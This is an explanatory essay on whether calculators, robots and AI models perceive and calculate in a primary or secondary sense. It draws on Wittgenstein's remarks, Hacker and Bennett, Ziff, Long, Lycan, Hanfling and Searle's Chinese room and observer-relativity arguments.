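# Do machines perceive and calculate? Primary and secondary senses of the words

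## What calculators and robots do, and the words used for it

People describe machines with verbs they first learned to use for people and animals. They say that calculators add, robots see, and a phone recognises its owner's face. Philosophers of mind and language ask whether such sentences are true, and whether the verbs mean the same in them as in talk about people. One tradition draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian-born philosopher who looked for the meaning of words in what people do with them. Philosophers in this tradition hold that machines perceive and calculate only in a secondary sense. The primary sense of a word is the use that people learn and explain first, and they can understand it without knowing the word's other uses. They can understand a secondary sense only if they already understand the primary one. Other philosophers dispute this account of machines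 and hold one of three rival views. None of the four views depends on a disagreement about engineering, so their supporters can all accept the same plain account of what goes on inside the devices.

### Four devices

An ionization smoke alarm contains two electrically charged plates and a small quantity of radioactive material, in most models americium-241. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains how it works. The material gives off particles that knock electrons out of air molecules. Molecules that lose electrons become positive ions, and the freed electrons attach to other molecules, which become negative ions. The plates attract the ions, producing a small, steady current. When smoke enters, its particles attach to the ions and neutralise them, which weakens the current. Once the current falls below a fixed threshold, a circuit switches on the horn.

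One can describe all this without verbs of perception. NIST, the US standards institute, uses such verbs when it explains smoke alarms to householders: they "detect fires by sensing small particles in the air", and then they "signal the alarm to sound". The wording is ordinary, but "sensing" takes particles as its object, while "detect" takes fires. Steam from a shower can also set off the horn. Nothing in the chamber distinguishes this from an alarm caused by a fire, but the household calls it a false alarm because people install the device to warn them of fires.

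A pocket calculator works by switching. When someone presses 7, +, 5 and =, each key closes a contact, and a chip stores each digit as a pattern of high and low voltages. If 1 stands for high, 7 is 0111 and 5 is 0101. An adding circuit combines the two patterns column by column, starting from the right. In each column, the output is high if an odd number of inputs are high, and a high voltage carries to the next column if at least two are. The result is 1100, which is twelve in binary. Many calculators store each decimal digit separately, so when a result is more than nine, as it is here, another circuit adds 0110 (six), which leaves 0010 (two) in the units place and a carry for the tens. Segments of the display then light up in the shapes "1" and "2". People say that the calculator adds, works out the total and gets the answer right.

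One example of a robot is Stanley, a driverless car that finished a 132-mile course in the Mojave Desert in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* counts it among the milestones of artificial intelligence. In a robot with a camera, a lens focuses light on a grid of sensors, and each sensor produces a number that increases with the brightness at its point. A program does arithmetic on these numbers to produce others, such as an estimate of how far ahead the track is clear, which then determine the steering and braking. Onlookers say that the robot saw a ditch, or that it mistook a shadow for one.

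The last device is an AI model that answers questions about pictures. A user supplies a photograph and types "How many cups are on the table?" Typically, software cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch, and each piece of the question, into a list of numbers. The model combines these lists through many layers of multiplication and addition, using values adjusted during training, and produces a score for each possible next word. The software picks a word, appends it and runs the process again. Users say that the model looked at the picture and counted the cups. Unlike the other three devices, this one can produce output that contains the disputed verbs, as when it prints "I can see three cups".

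### Detecting and perceiving

To detect something is to reliably enter a state that depends on whether some condition holds. A smoke alarm detects smoke in this sense, and so does a dog asleep in the same room. But the dog also smells the smoke. It wakes, coughs, whines at the door and may avoid the kitchen the next day. Smelling, like seeing and hearing, is a way of perceiving, and the dispute is over what perceiving requires beyond detecting.

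On one view, a machine sees if it detects enough differences and puts them to enough uses. A robot registers thousands of differences where an alarm registers one, and it uses them to steer as well as to stop. On the opposing view, no amount of detection is enough for sight unless what the creature detects also matters to it, for instance by frightening or pleasing it.

In remark 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein wrote that one can say "it sees" or "it is blind", "it hears" or "it is deaf", only of a living human being and of what "resembles (behaves like)" one. To check whether one of these verbs fits a machine, it helps to ask whether the word for losing the ability fits too. An alarm with a flat battery has stopped working, but no one would say it has lost its sense of smell. Engineers do say that a robot with a broken camera is blind on one side, because it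 then bumps into things on that side, much as a person might. Sebastian Sunday Grève points out in *Artificial Forms of Life* (2023) that a thing can resemble a living human being, and behave like one, without being human or even alive. So the remark ties the verbs to a certain kind of behaviour without excluding machines by definition, and it leaves open how much resemblance is enough.

### Producing a result and working it out

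Calculating, in the sense under dispute, is similarly more than producing the right result. It is working out a result by following rules, with the possibility of making mistakes and correcting them. A pupil who copies "12" from the answer page has the right result but has not calculated it, whereas one who has worked it out can also reject 11 as a mistake, show her steps, and try another method when someone doubts her.

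Oron Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, makes a related distinction between mental calculation and physical computation. He uses "mental calculation" for what someone does when multiplying 345 by 872, in the head or with pencil and paper. The person is largely aware of the process and controls it. Physical computation is what scientists attribute to brains and desktop machines. Mental calculation contrasts with other things that minds do, such as dreaming or falling in love, and physical computation with other physical processes, such as digestion and the motion of planets. The word "compute" is used for both, but a theory of one need not be a theory of the other.

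The calculator is not quite like either of the two pupils. It does not copy, since its circuit performs carries that match those in the written method. But if a faulty gate makes it display 13, only the owner calls that wrong. Engineers can add a second circuit that checks the first and repeats the sum when the outputs disagree, and such a machine does, in a way, correct itself. Someone who thinks that correction is what makes a process calculation may conclude that this machine calculates. But one can still ask what makes the second circuit's output a verdict on the first, since it is also just a pattern of voltages.

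Human cases do not fit the strict definition neatly. In remark 236, Wittgenstein asks whether we should deny that calculating prodigies calculate if they get the right answer but cannot say how. He replies only, in parentheses, "A family of cases." If calculating required being able to show one's steps, the prodigies would not qualify and a calculator with a printout might, which seems backwards. A defender of the strict definition can answer that a prodigy is still a person who learned what sums are for and would be dismayed to find an answer wrong. This answer makes the person's surrounding life the test of calculating, rather than the steps, as the Wittgensteinian tradition does.

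### When "computer" was a job

The English word "computer" referred to a person for some three centuries before it referred to a machine. Observatories and almanac offices, and later aircraft laboratories, hired computers to do long calculations by hand. A supervisor could break a large problem into steps so small that a computer who knew only how to add and subtract could do her share without knowing what the figures were for.

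Alan Turing, the English mathematician, based his 1936 analysis of computation on human calculators of this kind. He described an abstract device with an unlimited row of memory locations and a processor that has a finite number of possible states. At each step the processor writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one place left or right. A table determines its action and next state, based only on the current symbol and state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing argued from the limits of human thought and perception that such a machine could replicate any step-by-step procedure a person can carry out on symbols, and later writers have almost universally agreed.

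The model includes the steps a clerk follows but not her training or her embarrassment over mistakes. Engineers now use "computing" for any physical process whose states they can map onto the steps of a mathematical function, a rule that pairs each input with one output. Some theorists have since applied the word to people again, in a new way. Defenders of the classical computational theory of mind say that the mind is literally a computing system, and they reject the label "computer metaphor". People have thus applied the word to clerks, then to machines, then to minds, but that order does not settle whether they meant the same thing each time.

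### Five ways to extend a word

Sometimes an existing word already covers a new case. People said "fly" of birds long before there were aeroplanes. An aeroplane keeps itself up and moves through the air, so it flies, and the verb needs no separate definition for aircraft. This is a wider literal use. A computer simulation of flight, however, does not fly, and sceptics about thinking machines emphasize that comparison. Part of the dispute about calculators is whether they really add, as an aeroplane really flies, or only simulate adding.

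A technical redefinition gives a word a new rule of use. In physics, work is force multiplied by the distance something moves in the direction of the force. A porter who stands still with a trunk on his shoulder does no work on the trunk, even if he gets tired. The engineers' "computing" is also a redefinition, and a very permissive one if, as Shagrir argues, the usual conditions for computing don't exclude stomachs and washing machines.

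"Healthy" gains new uses in a different way. Aristotle observed in *Metaphysics* that everything healthy is related to health, whether by preserving it, producing it, being a symptom of it or being capable of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Metaphysics* (2000) contrasts this with plain ambiguity, as in "dining table" and "tide table", where the two senses have no common centre. The same encyclopedia's *Medieval Theories of Analogy* describes a stock medieval example, in which an animal has health and people call its diet healthy because it causes that health, though the diet has none itself. Medieval writers also called these the primary and secondary senses, which can be confused with Wittgenstein's use of similar terms. One can replace "a healthy diet" with "food that keeps the eater well", which states the link without using the word "healthy".

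In remark 282, Wittgenstein grants that children at play say dolls are in pain, and he calls this a secondary use of the concept. He then asks the reader to imagine people who ascribed pain only to inanimate things and pitied only dolls. They would have the game without the part of life that gives it its point, like children who learn from others to play trains though their tribe knows nothing of trains. The parallel for arithmetic would be a community that said calculators "add" but never said this of people. Oswald Hanfling, a commentator on Wittgenstein, thought the train example was weaker because children can play the game without having heard of real trains. Marchesin, in *The Philosophical Significance of Secondary Uses of Language in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*, replies that they would then be playing a different game.

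Marchesin finds three marks of a secondary use in the second part of the *Investigations*, and a child's use of "in pain" for a doll has all three. Nobody points to a doll to explain what pain is, nobody can understand talk of a doll's pain without knowing of pain in people, and the child has no other way to say the same thing within the game. Marchesin adds that nothing about the nature of pain follows from the doll's being "in pain".

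A secondary use of a word need not be a sham. Where he introduces the two terms, Wittgenstein says that only someone who has learned to calculate on paper or out loud can understand what calculating in the head is. An imagined objector asks whether this means he isn't really calculating when he does it in his head. Wittgenstein replies that the objector himself already distinguishes calculating in the head from calculation that others can perceive, and that he can learn what the first is only by learning the second. If the use of "calculate" for silent arithmetic depends on a prior use in this way, such dependence cannot by itself show that a calculator only pretends to calculate. Philosophers in this tradition need a further reason to say that, and they find it in what the machine's life lacks.

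The remaining way is metaphor, which describes one thing as something it is not. A speaker can usually make the same point in other words. In an example Marchesin borrows from the philosopher Cora Diamond, someone who calls man the cancer of the planet can say instead that humankind is an invasive species destroying ecosystems. Wittgenstein denied that secondary senses are metaphorical, a claim that needs separate tests.

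The sentence "machines only compute in a derivative sense" therefore has at least five meanings.

| How speakers extended "compute" | What the sentence then means | Does the calculator add? |
|---|---|---|
| Wider literal use | At most that people computed first; as a claim about meaning it is false | Yes, as people do |
| Technical redefinition | Engineers have given the word a second definition | Yes, by that definition; whether it does what the clerk did is a separate question |
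| As with "healthy" | The machine has the name because it serves people who compute | No; its users add, with its help |
| Secondary use | Only someone who knows what it is for people to calculate can understand the claim | Yes, in a secondary sense, from which nothing follows about what calculating is |
| Metaphor | The machine does something else, which plainer words would describe | No; it switches voltages |

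Two people can accept the sentence for different reasons and agree on almost nothing else. An engineer may accept it because the textbook definition differs from the dictionary's, and think that the machine lacks nothing important. A reader of Wittgenstein may accept it because the machine has no life in which a wrong sum could matter. The engineer doesn't treat the word "only" as a criticism of the machine, but the word is central to the other reader's argument.

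### Four positions

Philosophers who apply Wittgenstein's distinction to machines hold that machines can properly be said to see and add only in a secondary sense, because they have nothing that corresponds to pleasure, revulsion or shame. John Searle held that users read the computing into the machine, since computation, in a phrase that Shagrir quotes, is "assigned relative to observers". Others hold that a calculator calculates in the same sense as a schoolchild does, whatever else it may lack. Sunday Grève argues that such words could come to apply fully to a machine, because a machine could share the human form of life. "Form of life" is Wittgenstein's term for the common pattern of activity within which words have their use.

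## The view that machines perceive and calculate only in a secondary sense

Wittgenstein left scattered remarks about machines, many of them questions, but no theory. Later philosophers built the view from these remarks. Nyiri notes in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* that Wittgenstein died before computers had gained much public attention. His examples include pianolas, looms and gramophone records. The philosophers who followed him agree that words such as "see" and "think" belong first to living beings, but disagree about whether a machine falls short because of how it behaves or because of what it is. Some are more willing to say that machines calculate than that they feel or reason.

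### Stones, flies, dolls and chairs

Commentators often begin with remark 281 of the *Investigations*, which concerns living human beings and what behaves like them. In remark 284, Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. He says one might as well ascribe a sensation to a number. The difficulty goes away when the reader looks at a wriggling fly, and pain "seems able to get a foothold here".

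Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, asks what a fly has that a stone lacks when we attribute pain to the fly. We know that flies evade capture, look for food and resist confinement, so we see a fly's wriggling as an attempt to get free. Movement alone is not enough. A battery-powered toy beetle can crawl realistically over a table, but once we know it is a toy, its crawling gives us no basis for attributing pain to it.

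In remarks 359 and 360 Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think or be in pain. He answers with another question, whether we should call the human body such a machine, since it surely comes as close as possible to being one. When someone protests that a machine surely cannot think, he replies that this is not an empirical statement. We say only of a human being and what is like one that it thinks, he goes on, though we also say it of dolls, and no doubt of spirits. Since he had already called talk of a doll's pain a secondary use, the remark suggests that machines might also be said to think in a secondary sense. He doesn't say so himself, but later philosophers did.

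In remark 361, Wittgenstein imagines a chair thinking to itself and asks whether it does this in one of its parts or in the air around it. Nobody feels the need to ask where a person says things to himself, but the question seems to need an answer for the chair because we want to know how the chair is supposed to be like a human being, and whether, for instance, its head is at the top of the back. We would be similarly puzzled by a pocket calculator that was "thinking about a sum" until someone told us what in the calculator corresponded to a frown, a pause or a second attempt.

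### The argument from pleasure, revulsion and shame

None of these remarks mentions pleasure, revulsion or shame. The argument from those feelings explains, in six steps, what behaving like a living being involves.

1. People learn and explain words such as "see", "smell" and "calculate" from the conduct of living beings.
2. In that conduct, perceiving goes with enjoying what one perceives, recoiling from it or looking away in shame. Calculating goes with taking care, making mistakes and putting them right.
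3. These connections are part of what the words mean, and do not merely happen to accompany seeing or calculating.
4. Machines enjoy nothing, recoil from nothing and are ashamed of nothing, and it doesn't matter to them whether a sum comes out right.
5. So machines do not perceive or calculate in the sense that people learn first.
6. People nevertheless say that machines see and add, and others understand them, but only because they already know the words from their use about living beings. The words therefore apply to machines in a secondary sense.

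The argument depends mostly on step 3. People who see also breathe, but no one thinks that breathing is part of the meaning of "see". A supporter needs a reason to treat revulsion differently, and the best available is that feeling helps in teaching the word. A father can tell that his daughter has smelled the sour milk because she pulls a face and pushes the cup away, and on such occasions he teaches her to say "it smells". She breathes whatever she smells, so he can't use her breathing to teach her the word. Shame has a similar connection with sight. A man who opens the wrong door and finds someone undressing looks away because of what he has seen. A camera could record the same scene, but nothing it did afterwards would count as shame.

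This supports step 3 but does not prove it. We also tell what people see from conduct that involves little feeling, such as catching a ball or stepping over a kerb, and robots can do such things. Supporters of the view must say that a creature with only those abilities would not see in the primary sense, and cases of people who perceive without the usual feelings are directly relevant to that claim. Step 6 also needs more argument, because supporters still have to show that people who say a robot sees are not using a redefined word or a metaphor.

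Oswald Hanfling gives step 2 some support in Cherry and Hanfling's symposium *Machines as Persons?* (1991). He warns that asking whether machines could think may make thinking sound like one particular activity, like making a noise. He holds that we can't treat thinking apart from a person's other qualities. He would rather ask how far a machine could take part in the whole complex of activities, attitudes, feelings and moral relationships that we regard as essential to being a person. Someone who extends this view to seeing will expect a thing that only registers light to have too little of that complex to count as seeing.

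Christopher Cherry, the other contributor, begins with a story by E. T. A. Hoffmann. A student named Nathaniel falls in love with Olympia, a clockwork doll that he takes for a woman. Her maker has fitted her with what seem to be real eyes. Another student, Siegmund, finds her walk too measured and her singing soulless, and he calls her eyes lifeless: "I could even say sightless". He says this because nothing in her manner responds to what is in front of her, not because he has tested her eyesight. Readers understand him without any explanation, which is some evidence that they too connect seeing with a responsive life, though a story cannot settle what "see" means.

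Long describes a modern Olympia, a sociable robot that turns its head, trains its cameras on us and opens its lips in a "smile". He grants that it perhaps detects us as familiar shapes or voices, but doubts that the smile could express pleasure at seeing us, because the robot has no desires or feelings that arise naturally in it. This comes close to the argument from pleasure, but Long's reasoning is broader. He thinks that behaviour has psychological meaning only when it grows out of a creature's own needs and interests, and that only living things have these.

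Long takes the starkest version of this idea from the philosopher Paul Ziff, who wrote in "The Feelings of Robots" that only living creatures can literally have feelings. Ziff held that it is contradictory to say a robot feels tired, because "robot" refers to something that isn't alive and "feels tired" applies only to living things. He added that designers can make a robot act however they like, even exhausted after lifting a feather or crying out when caressed, and that more fitting reactions would still be the designers' choice. If Ziff is right, step 4 holds for every machine, and there is no need to examine each feeling separately.

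Jay Rosenberg, whose work Long sets against Ziff's, reached a related conclusion about a single program. ELIZA, by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a therapist by picking key words out of a client's sentences and turning them into questions. Rosenberg agreed that ELIZA didn't understand but thought the real trouble was that "she doesn't – and can't – care". A human therapist has interests and says things for reasons that serve them. Rosenberg wrote that a computer does not "yet" have needs or goals, but he believed that a machine with them is logically possible.

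### Does the argument reach calculating?

Arithmetic lacks the obvious connection with pleasure and disgust that seeing and smelling have, and even the strictest writers are less firm about it. Ziff wrote, "Robots may calculate but they will not literally reason." He also allowed that they may take things but not literally borrow them, and may voice apologies but not literally make any. He grouped calculating with taking, a performance that a machine can go through, and not with borrowing, which involves an intention to give the thing back. Long likewise says that one can speak of a Mars probe as calculating and choosing the best strategy for its makers' purposes, but denies that it can reason for purposes of its own. So a philosopher who holds that machines calculate only in a secondary sense needs an argument beyond the claim that machines are not alive. Wittgensteinians look for one in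 the difference between producing a correct result and following a rule.

Wittgenstein approaches that difference in his posthumous *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. He asks whether a calculating machine calculates, and imagines one that came into existence by accident. Someone accidentally presses its keys, or an animal walks across them, and the machine produces the product of 25 and 20. Inside, it may be just like a machine from a shop, but no one made it to do sums, and no one wanted the answer or will use it. Wittgenstein comments that mathematical signs must also be in use "in mufti", or in civilian clothes. People use "25" and "20" to count chairs and pay wages, and he thinks this use outside mathematics gives the signs their meaning and makes the game with signs into mathematics.

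A shop's calculator differs from the accidental one in Wittgenstein's example because its owners add up bills with it. If a shopkeeper found the accidental machine and began to use it at the till, it would become an ordinary calculator without any change to its parts. A supporter can conclude that the machine calculates only in a sense derived from the shopkeeper's calculating. The example doesn't force that conclusion, since one could also say that the machine really calculates once it has a place in people's lives.

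Rosenberg raised a similar doubt about a living creature, Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to count. Rosenberg thought that people doubt Hans's ability because they don't know what a horse does with mathematical talents. The chimpanzees Sarah and Washoe were more convincing as users of signs because they "talked" about things that mattered to them, such as tickling, car rides and bananas. If this is right, being alive and having feelings is not enough for calculating, and Hans would also have needed some use for numbers.

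Another argument, which Raleigh discusses in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, uses Wittgenstein's example of the pianola, a piano that plays itself from a roll of punched paper. Wittgenstein observes that the holes seem to give orders, which the keys and hammers carry out. The argument is that a hole's meaning cannot simply be its effect on the mechanism, because a pianola in bad condition responds to the same roll with hisses and bangs. Anyone who says that the meaning is the effect on a pianola in good condition already has a standard for what the pianola ought to play. Raleigh concludes that a purely causal account of a mechanism cannot distinguish correct from incorrect working unless the person giving the account takes the meaning for granted.

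Likewise, an engineer can explain why the calculator with the faulty gate shows 13 as completely as why a sound calculator shows 12, without ever mentioning that 13 is wrong. In remarks 193 and 194, Wittgenstein notices how easily people overlook this when they speak as if a machine's parts could move in only one way, forgetting that the parts might bend, break off or melt. Someone who says that a calculator has to show 12 is thinking of an ideal machine whose parts never fail, and has used the rule of addition to decide what that machine does.

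This can't be the whole case against machines, because it applies to brains as well. A complete account of a pupil's nerve cells would explain her wrong answers and her right ones in the same terms. On this view, the pupil differs from the machine because she takes part in a practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a recent restatement of the view, argues that a machine can produce sequences that match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule for adding. To follow a rule, on this account, is to belong to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

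Critics can object that people constantly evaluate and correct machines, for example by testing calculators before selling them or telling chatbots that an answer is wrong. Supporters of the view then have to distinguish correcting from repairing. A pupil who wrongly writes 13 for a sum can feel foolish afterwards and catch the same mistake in a friend's work. A technician who replaces a gate changes what the calculator will display next time, but the calculator does not take part in the exchange as someone who was wrong. This distinction relies on the care mentioned in step 2. The pupil treats the sum as something to get right, whether or not she has any particular feeling while she adds.

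### What Hacker and Bennett say about computers

Peter Hacker, a British philosopher and commentator on Wittgenstein, discusses the subject in *Men, minds and machines* (1990). According to the abstract, a wide range of expressions apply "literally or primarily" only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them. Computers can "calculate" far faster than mathematicians, and chess-playing machines can "beat" chess masters, but the abstract puts both verbs in quotation marks. Machines have purposes, but only those that their designers gave them. The phrase "literally or primarily" allows two readings of "the computer calculates". The sentence is a figure of speech if the word applies literally only to living beings, but it may be plainly true in a secondary sense if the word only applies primarily to them.

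Hacker later wrote *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* with the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett, first published in 2003. They mainly object to saying that brains see, think and decide. Drawing on remark 281, they hold that such words make sense only when applied to a whole person or animal, not to one of its organs. Scientists sometimes defend this way of speaking by comparing the brain with a computer that manipulates symbols according to rules. Bennett and Hacker reject both the comparison and this description of computers. Humphries, in *Do Brains Think?*, quotes their alternative description from a 2007 book, that computers "produce results that will coincide with rule-governed, correct manipulation of symbols".

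When a calculator shows 12 for 7 + 5, its display coincides with what a person gets by adding correctly. Bennett and Hacker can accept "the computer calculates" if it means only that the results coincide. They would reject it as a description of how the machine arrives at the result, because electrical changes in a chip are not applications of a rule. Humphries explains that, in their view, anyone who says the computer follows rules has projected the designer's point of view into the machine. The designer had the rules of arithmetic in mind and chose circuits whose outputs would agree with them.

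This wording explains well why calculators are useful without supposing that they understand anything, but it doesn't establish that "calculate" applies to machines only in a secondary sense. An opponent may ask what a clerk's calculation involves beyond reliably reaching results that agree with the rules, and point to the human computers who worked without knowing what their figures were for. Bennett and Hacker's supporters must again appeal to the clerk's other abilities, such as noticing a mistake and going back to correct it.

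### Why opening the machine would not settle it

Supporters call their claim conceptual, meaning that it concerns what it makes sense to say about machines, so nobody could confirm or refute it by taking a machine apart. Hacker takes this view of philosophical questions in general. In a statement reprinted by Leiter Reports in *What is philosophy, round 372* (2013), he says that no scientific experiment can settle whether the mind is the brain or what a word means.

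In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated in the 1930s, Wittgenstein contrasts asking whether a machine can think with asking whether it can liquefy a gas. He says someone might have asked the question about gas a hundred years earlier, when people could understand it and wait for an engineer to succeed. But "a machine thinks (perceives, wishes)" seems "somehow nonsensical", as if one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour, when nothing would count as finding one. Nyiri quotes the philosopher Stuart Shanker making a similar point, that the concept of consciousness cannot be applied to a machine at all, which is different from saying that computers lack consciousness.

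The comparison with numbers needs care, because no one has found a use for "3 is green" like the one people have for "the robot saw the ditch". The view is consistent only if its supporters say that "the robot saw the ditch" is nonsense in the primary sense but makes sense in the secondary one. A child's remark that her doll is in pain works the same way. Some of Wittgenstein's followers use "nonsense" more freely than this distinction allows.

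The inside of the machine doesn't matter because of what Wittgensteinians call criteria. A criterion is a ground for using a word, and it is a ground because of what the word means. A dog's coughing and whining at the kitchen door are criteria for saying that it smells smoke, and people relied on them long before they knew anything about the nerves in a dog's nose. Suppose an engineer found circuits in a robot that closely matched the visual areas of a human brain. She would have learned a good deal about how the robot detects things. But if the robot still behaved like a smoke alarm that could move around, her discovery would not be a reason to say that it sees in the primary sense.

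This doesn't reduce seeing or pain to behaviour. Humphries points out that, for Bennett and Hacker, an animal may be in pain without showing it and may behave as if in pain when it isn't. They also accept that vision depends on certain nerve structures, which scientists can identify. Searle nevertheless accuses them of confusing the rules for using words with the facts they describe. Humphries thinks this charge fails but finds another objection stronger. The American philosopher W. V. Quine denied that we can divide the truth of a single statement into a part that depends on language and a part that depends on the facts. If he was right, discoveries about machines might gradually change what it makes sense to say about them.

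Wittgensteinians have their own reason to expect some change in the meanings of psychological words. Nyiri points to the end of remark 360, where Wittgenstein tells the reader to look at the word "to think" as a tool, and people can find new uses for a tool. Nyiri holds that psychological words apply to machines only figuratively in our present language, but he expects their meanings to shift if computers do work that would take intelligence in people and people's attitudes also change. He reports that the sociologist Sherry Turkle found signs of this in the 1980s, when older children told her that computers "think" but do not "feel".

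Turkle's observation bears on step 3. Children who learn to say that something thinks but feels nothing have learned a use of "think" that isn't connected with feeling. If everyone learned the word this way, the connection would no longer be part of its meaning. A supporter can answer that the children would then have a new concept with an old name, and would not have discovered that calculators were thinking all along. Sunday Grève, by contrast, thinks a machine could come to satisfy the concept we already have.

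### Machines that behave perfectly

On this view, machines see and calculate only in a secondary sense, however well they perform. A pocket calculator is more reliable than any clerk, but its reliability doesn't bring it any closer to calculating as the clerk does. The view therefore differs from the common complaints that a robot doesn't really see because it mistakes shadows for ditches, or that a chatbot doesn't really calculate because it gets long sums wrong. Those complaints are about performance, and engineers can answer them by building better machines. Ziff's point, as Long explains it, was never that a conscious machine would be too difficult, complicated or expensive to build.

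Supporters sometimes rest their case on a prediction about how robots will behave. Long criticises Anita Avramides, who writes on the problem of other minds, for suggesting that even a cleverly designed robot will sooner or later do something that changes our attitude to it. An argument that depends on this prediction fails if a robot never does such a thing.

William Lycan, an American philosopher who thinks that machines could have experiences, imagines such a robot, an android named Harry who behaves in all circumstances as a talented adult would. Lycan argues that we have the same evidence for Harry's feelings as for one another's. Long replies that Harry's behaviour resembles ours only as an actor's grief resembles a mourner's. Harry's goals are ultimately his designers' goals, and he has no stake of his own in food, friendship or survival. Lycan answers that Harry's purposes are still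 purposes, wherever they came from, and that his program will change with what he encounters. Daniel Dennett adds that evolution gave human brains their purposes too. Long responds that a growing organism develops into an agent with wants of its own, while a robot's purposes still come from other minds. This is a real difference between Harry and us, but Lycan can still ask why it should determine whether Harry sees the cup in front of him.

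Two more of Lycan's characters help to show what Long's view excludes. Scientists assemble Hubert from synthetic human cells, as an exact copy of an existing person. Long accepts that Hubert could have a mind, because he would be a living organism, so Long's objection to Harry isn't that Harry was made artificially. Henrietta is a woman whose nerve cells surgeons replace one by one with electronic parts, while her conversation and her reports of what she sees stay the same. Long is willing to count her as an organism as long as her body is largely living. Once the surgeons have replaced everything, he thinks the result may go on reporting Henrietta's feelings without having any, though he admits that it is hard to be confident about this. The case is awkward for him because "she sees" must stop being true in its primary sense at some point during the replacements, although her conduct has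 not changed.

Hanfling avoids this difficulty because he takes remark 281 literally and judges by behaviour. The machines people ordinarily meet behave too little like human beings for the words to apply. He asks us to imagine Edward, an artificial person who has lived among us for years, holds a steady job and has his colleagues' respect. One day Edward reveals that he is artificial. Hanfling thinks that we would not take back everything we had said about Edward's feelings, and that someone who kept denying them would be like a sceptic who doubts that other people have minds. Long suggests that we might simply refuse to believe Edward until he showed us how easily he could be taken apart, and that we might then change our minds.

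Hanfling's position, unlike Long's, implies that finding wires inside Edward can't show that he doesn't see in the primary sense, since no discovery inside a machine can show that it does. The claim that machines perceive and calculate only in a secondary sense then applies to calculators and the robots we know, but it could be false of some later machine.

On this view, a machine's body and conduct matter more than its command of language. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) applies remark 281 to language models and similarly concludes that even a system that fully mastered language would not thereby acquire the psychological features that go with animal life. Bodily features become relevant only when its use of language extends into activities more closely tied to movement. A chatbot that prints "I can see three cups" has produced a sentence that people use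 when they see, but it doesn't reach for a cup or avoid a chipped one.

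## The view that a machine's computing is read into it by its users

John Searle, an American philosopher, agreed with the Wittgensteinians that a calculator does not do what a clerk does, but for a different reason. They appealed to the way people learn the word "calculate" and to the machine's lack of shame. Searle argued that a physicist examining the device would find electrical changes but nothing that made them a sum. In his view, they count as a sum only because users treat the voltages and the marks on the display as numbers.

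### Intrinsic, derived and as-if meaning

Searle explained his terms with three remarks about thirst. A thirsty man wants something to drink, and his thirst is about drink whatever other people think. Searle called this intrinsic. The French sentence "J'ai soif" has meaning only because French speakers use it to say that they are thirsty, so its meaning is derived. A gardener who says that the lawn is thirsty speaks as if the grass wanted water. The grass wants nothing, so this is only an as-if description.

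A calculator's display is the same kind of case as the French sentence. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, gives the example of a pocket calculator that displays "844$", which means something to him but nothing to the machine. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, provides an as-if case when he asks how nails compute the distance they are to travel into a board from the impact of the hammer and the density of the wood. A carpenter could describe a nail this way, and even predict the right distance, but nobody thinks the nail works anything out.

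### From the Chinese room to the circuit

In the late 1970s, Searle visited an AI laboratory at Yale, where researchers claimed that their programs understood simple stories. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, illustrates the claim with the story of Jack and Jill. If asked why Jack went up the hill, such a program could answer that he went to fetch a pail of water.

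Searle replied in 1980 with the Chinese room. He imagines sitting alone in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the book prescribes and passes them back, and Chinese readers find his answers as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. Bishop stresses that the argument covers any program, not only the kind the Yale group wrote. Many critics have replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't.

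In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer at least manipulates symbols. In 1990 he withdrew this assumption and said that he should have seen the mistake ten years earlier. Müller distinguishes three levels at which people can describe a computer. At the physical level, toothed wheels, switches or transistors affect one another. At the syntactic level, people count some states of these parts as symbols of the same type, such as 0s and 1s, and give rules for changing them. At the symbolic level, the symbols stand for numbers, words or images. Searle had argued in the Chinese room that the syntactic level does not determine the symbolic one, and in 1990 he added that the physical level does not determine the syntactic one. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), a critical study, describes the newer question as whether a machine has symbols in the first place.

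Searle begins with the textbook account of a computer as something that changes 0s to 1s and back. A home computer contains no 0s or 1s, only states that people can treat as 0s and 1s. Voltages, cogs or water pipes can supply these states, and the philosopher Ned Block describes a gate that works using cats, mice and cheese. Defenders of computational theories of the mind compare this choice of materials to the way engineers can make carburettors from brass or steel. Searle answers that a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, which rules out materials such as pigeons, whereas a computer only needs states to which someone can assign symbols.

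He draws two conclusions. The first is that computing is everywhere. Even the wall behind him, he says, is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. The second, which he thinks is more fundamental, is that something computes only in relation to someone who assigns the symbols. "Computational states are not discovered within the physics," he writes, "they are assigned to the physics." He compares computers with chairs. An explorer might find a chair-shaped rock, but it functions as a chair only for people who sit on it or regard it as one.

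Some defenders of the claim that the brain computes accept part of this view. Suppose a machine multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times, adds by converting the numerals to binary, and handles binary numerals by writing and erasing single digits. These defenders admit that nothing in the circuit corresponds directly to multiplying, but they insist that the circuit really does manipulate 0s and 1s. Searle replies that they have no reason to treat the 0s and 1s differently from the multiplication, because the 0s and 1s depend on an interpreter as much as the 48 does.

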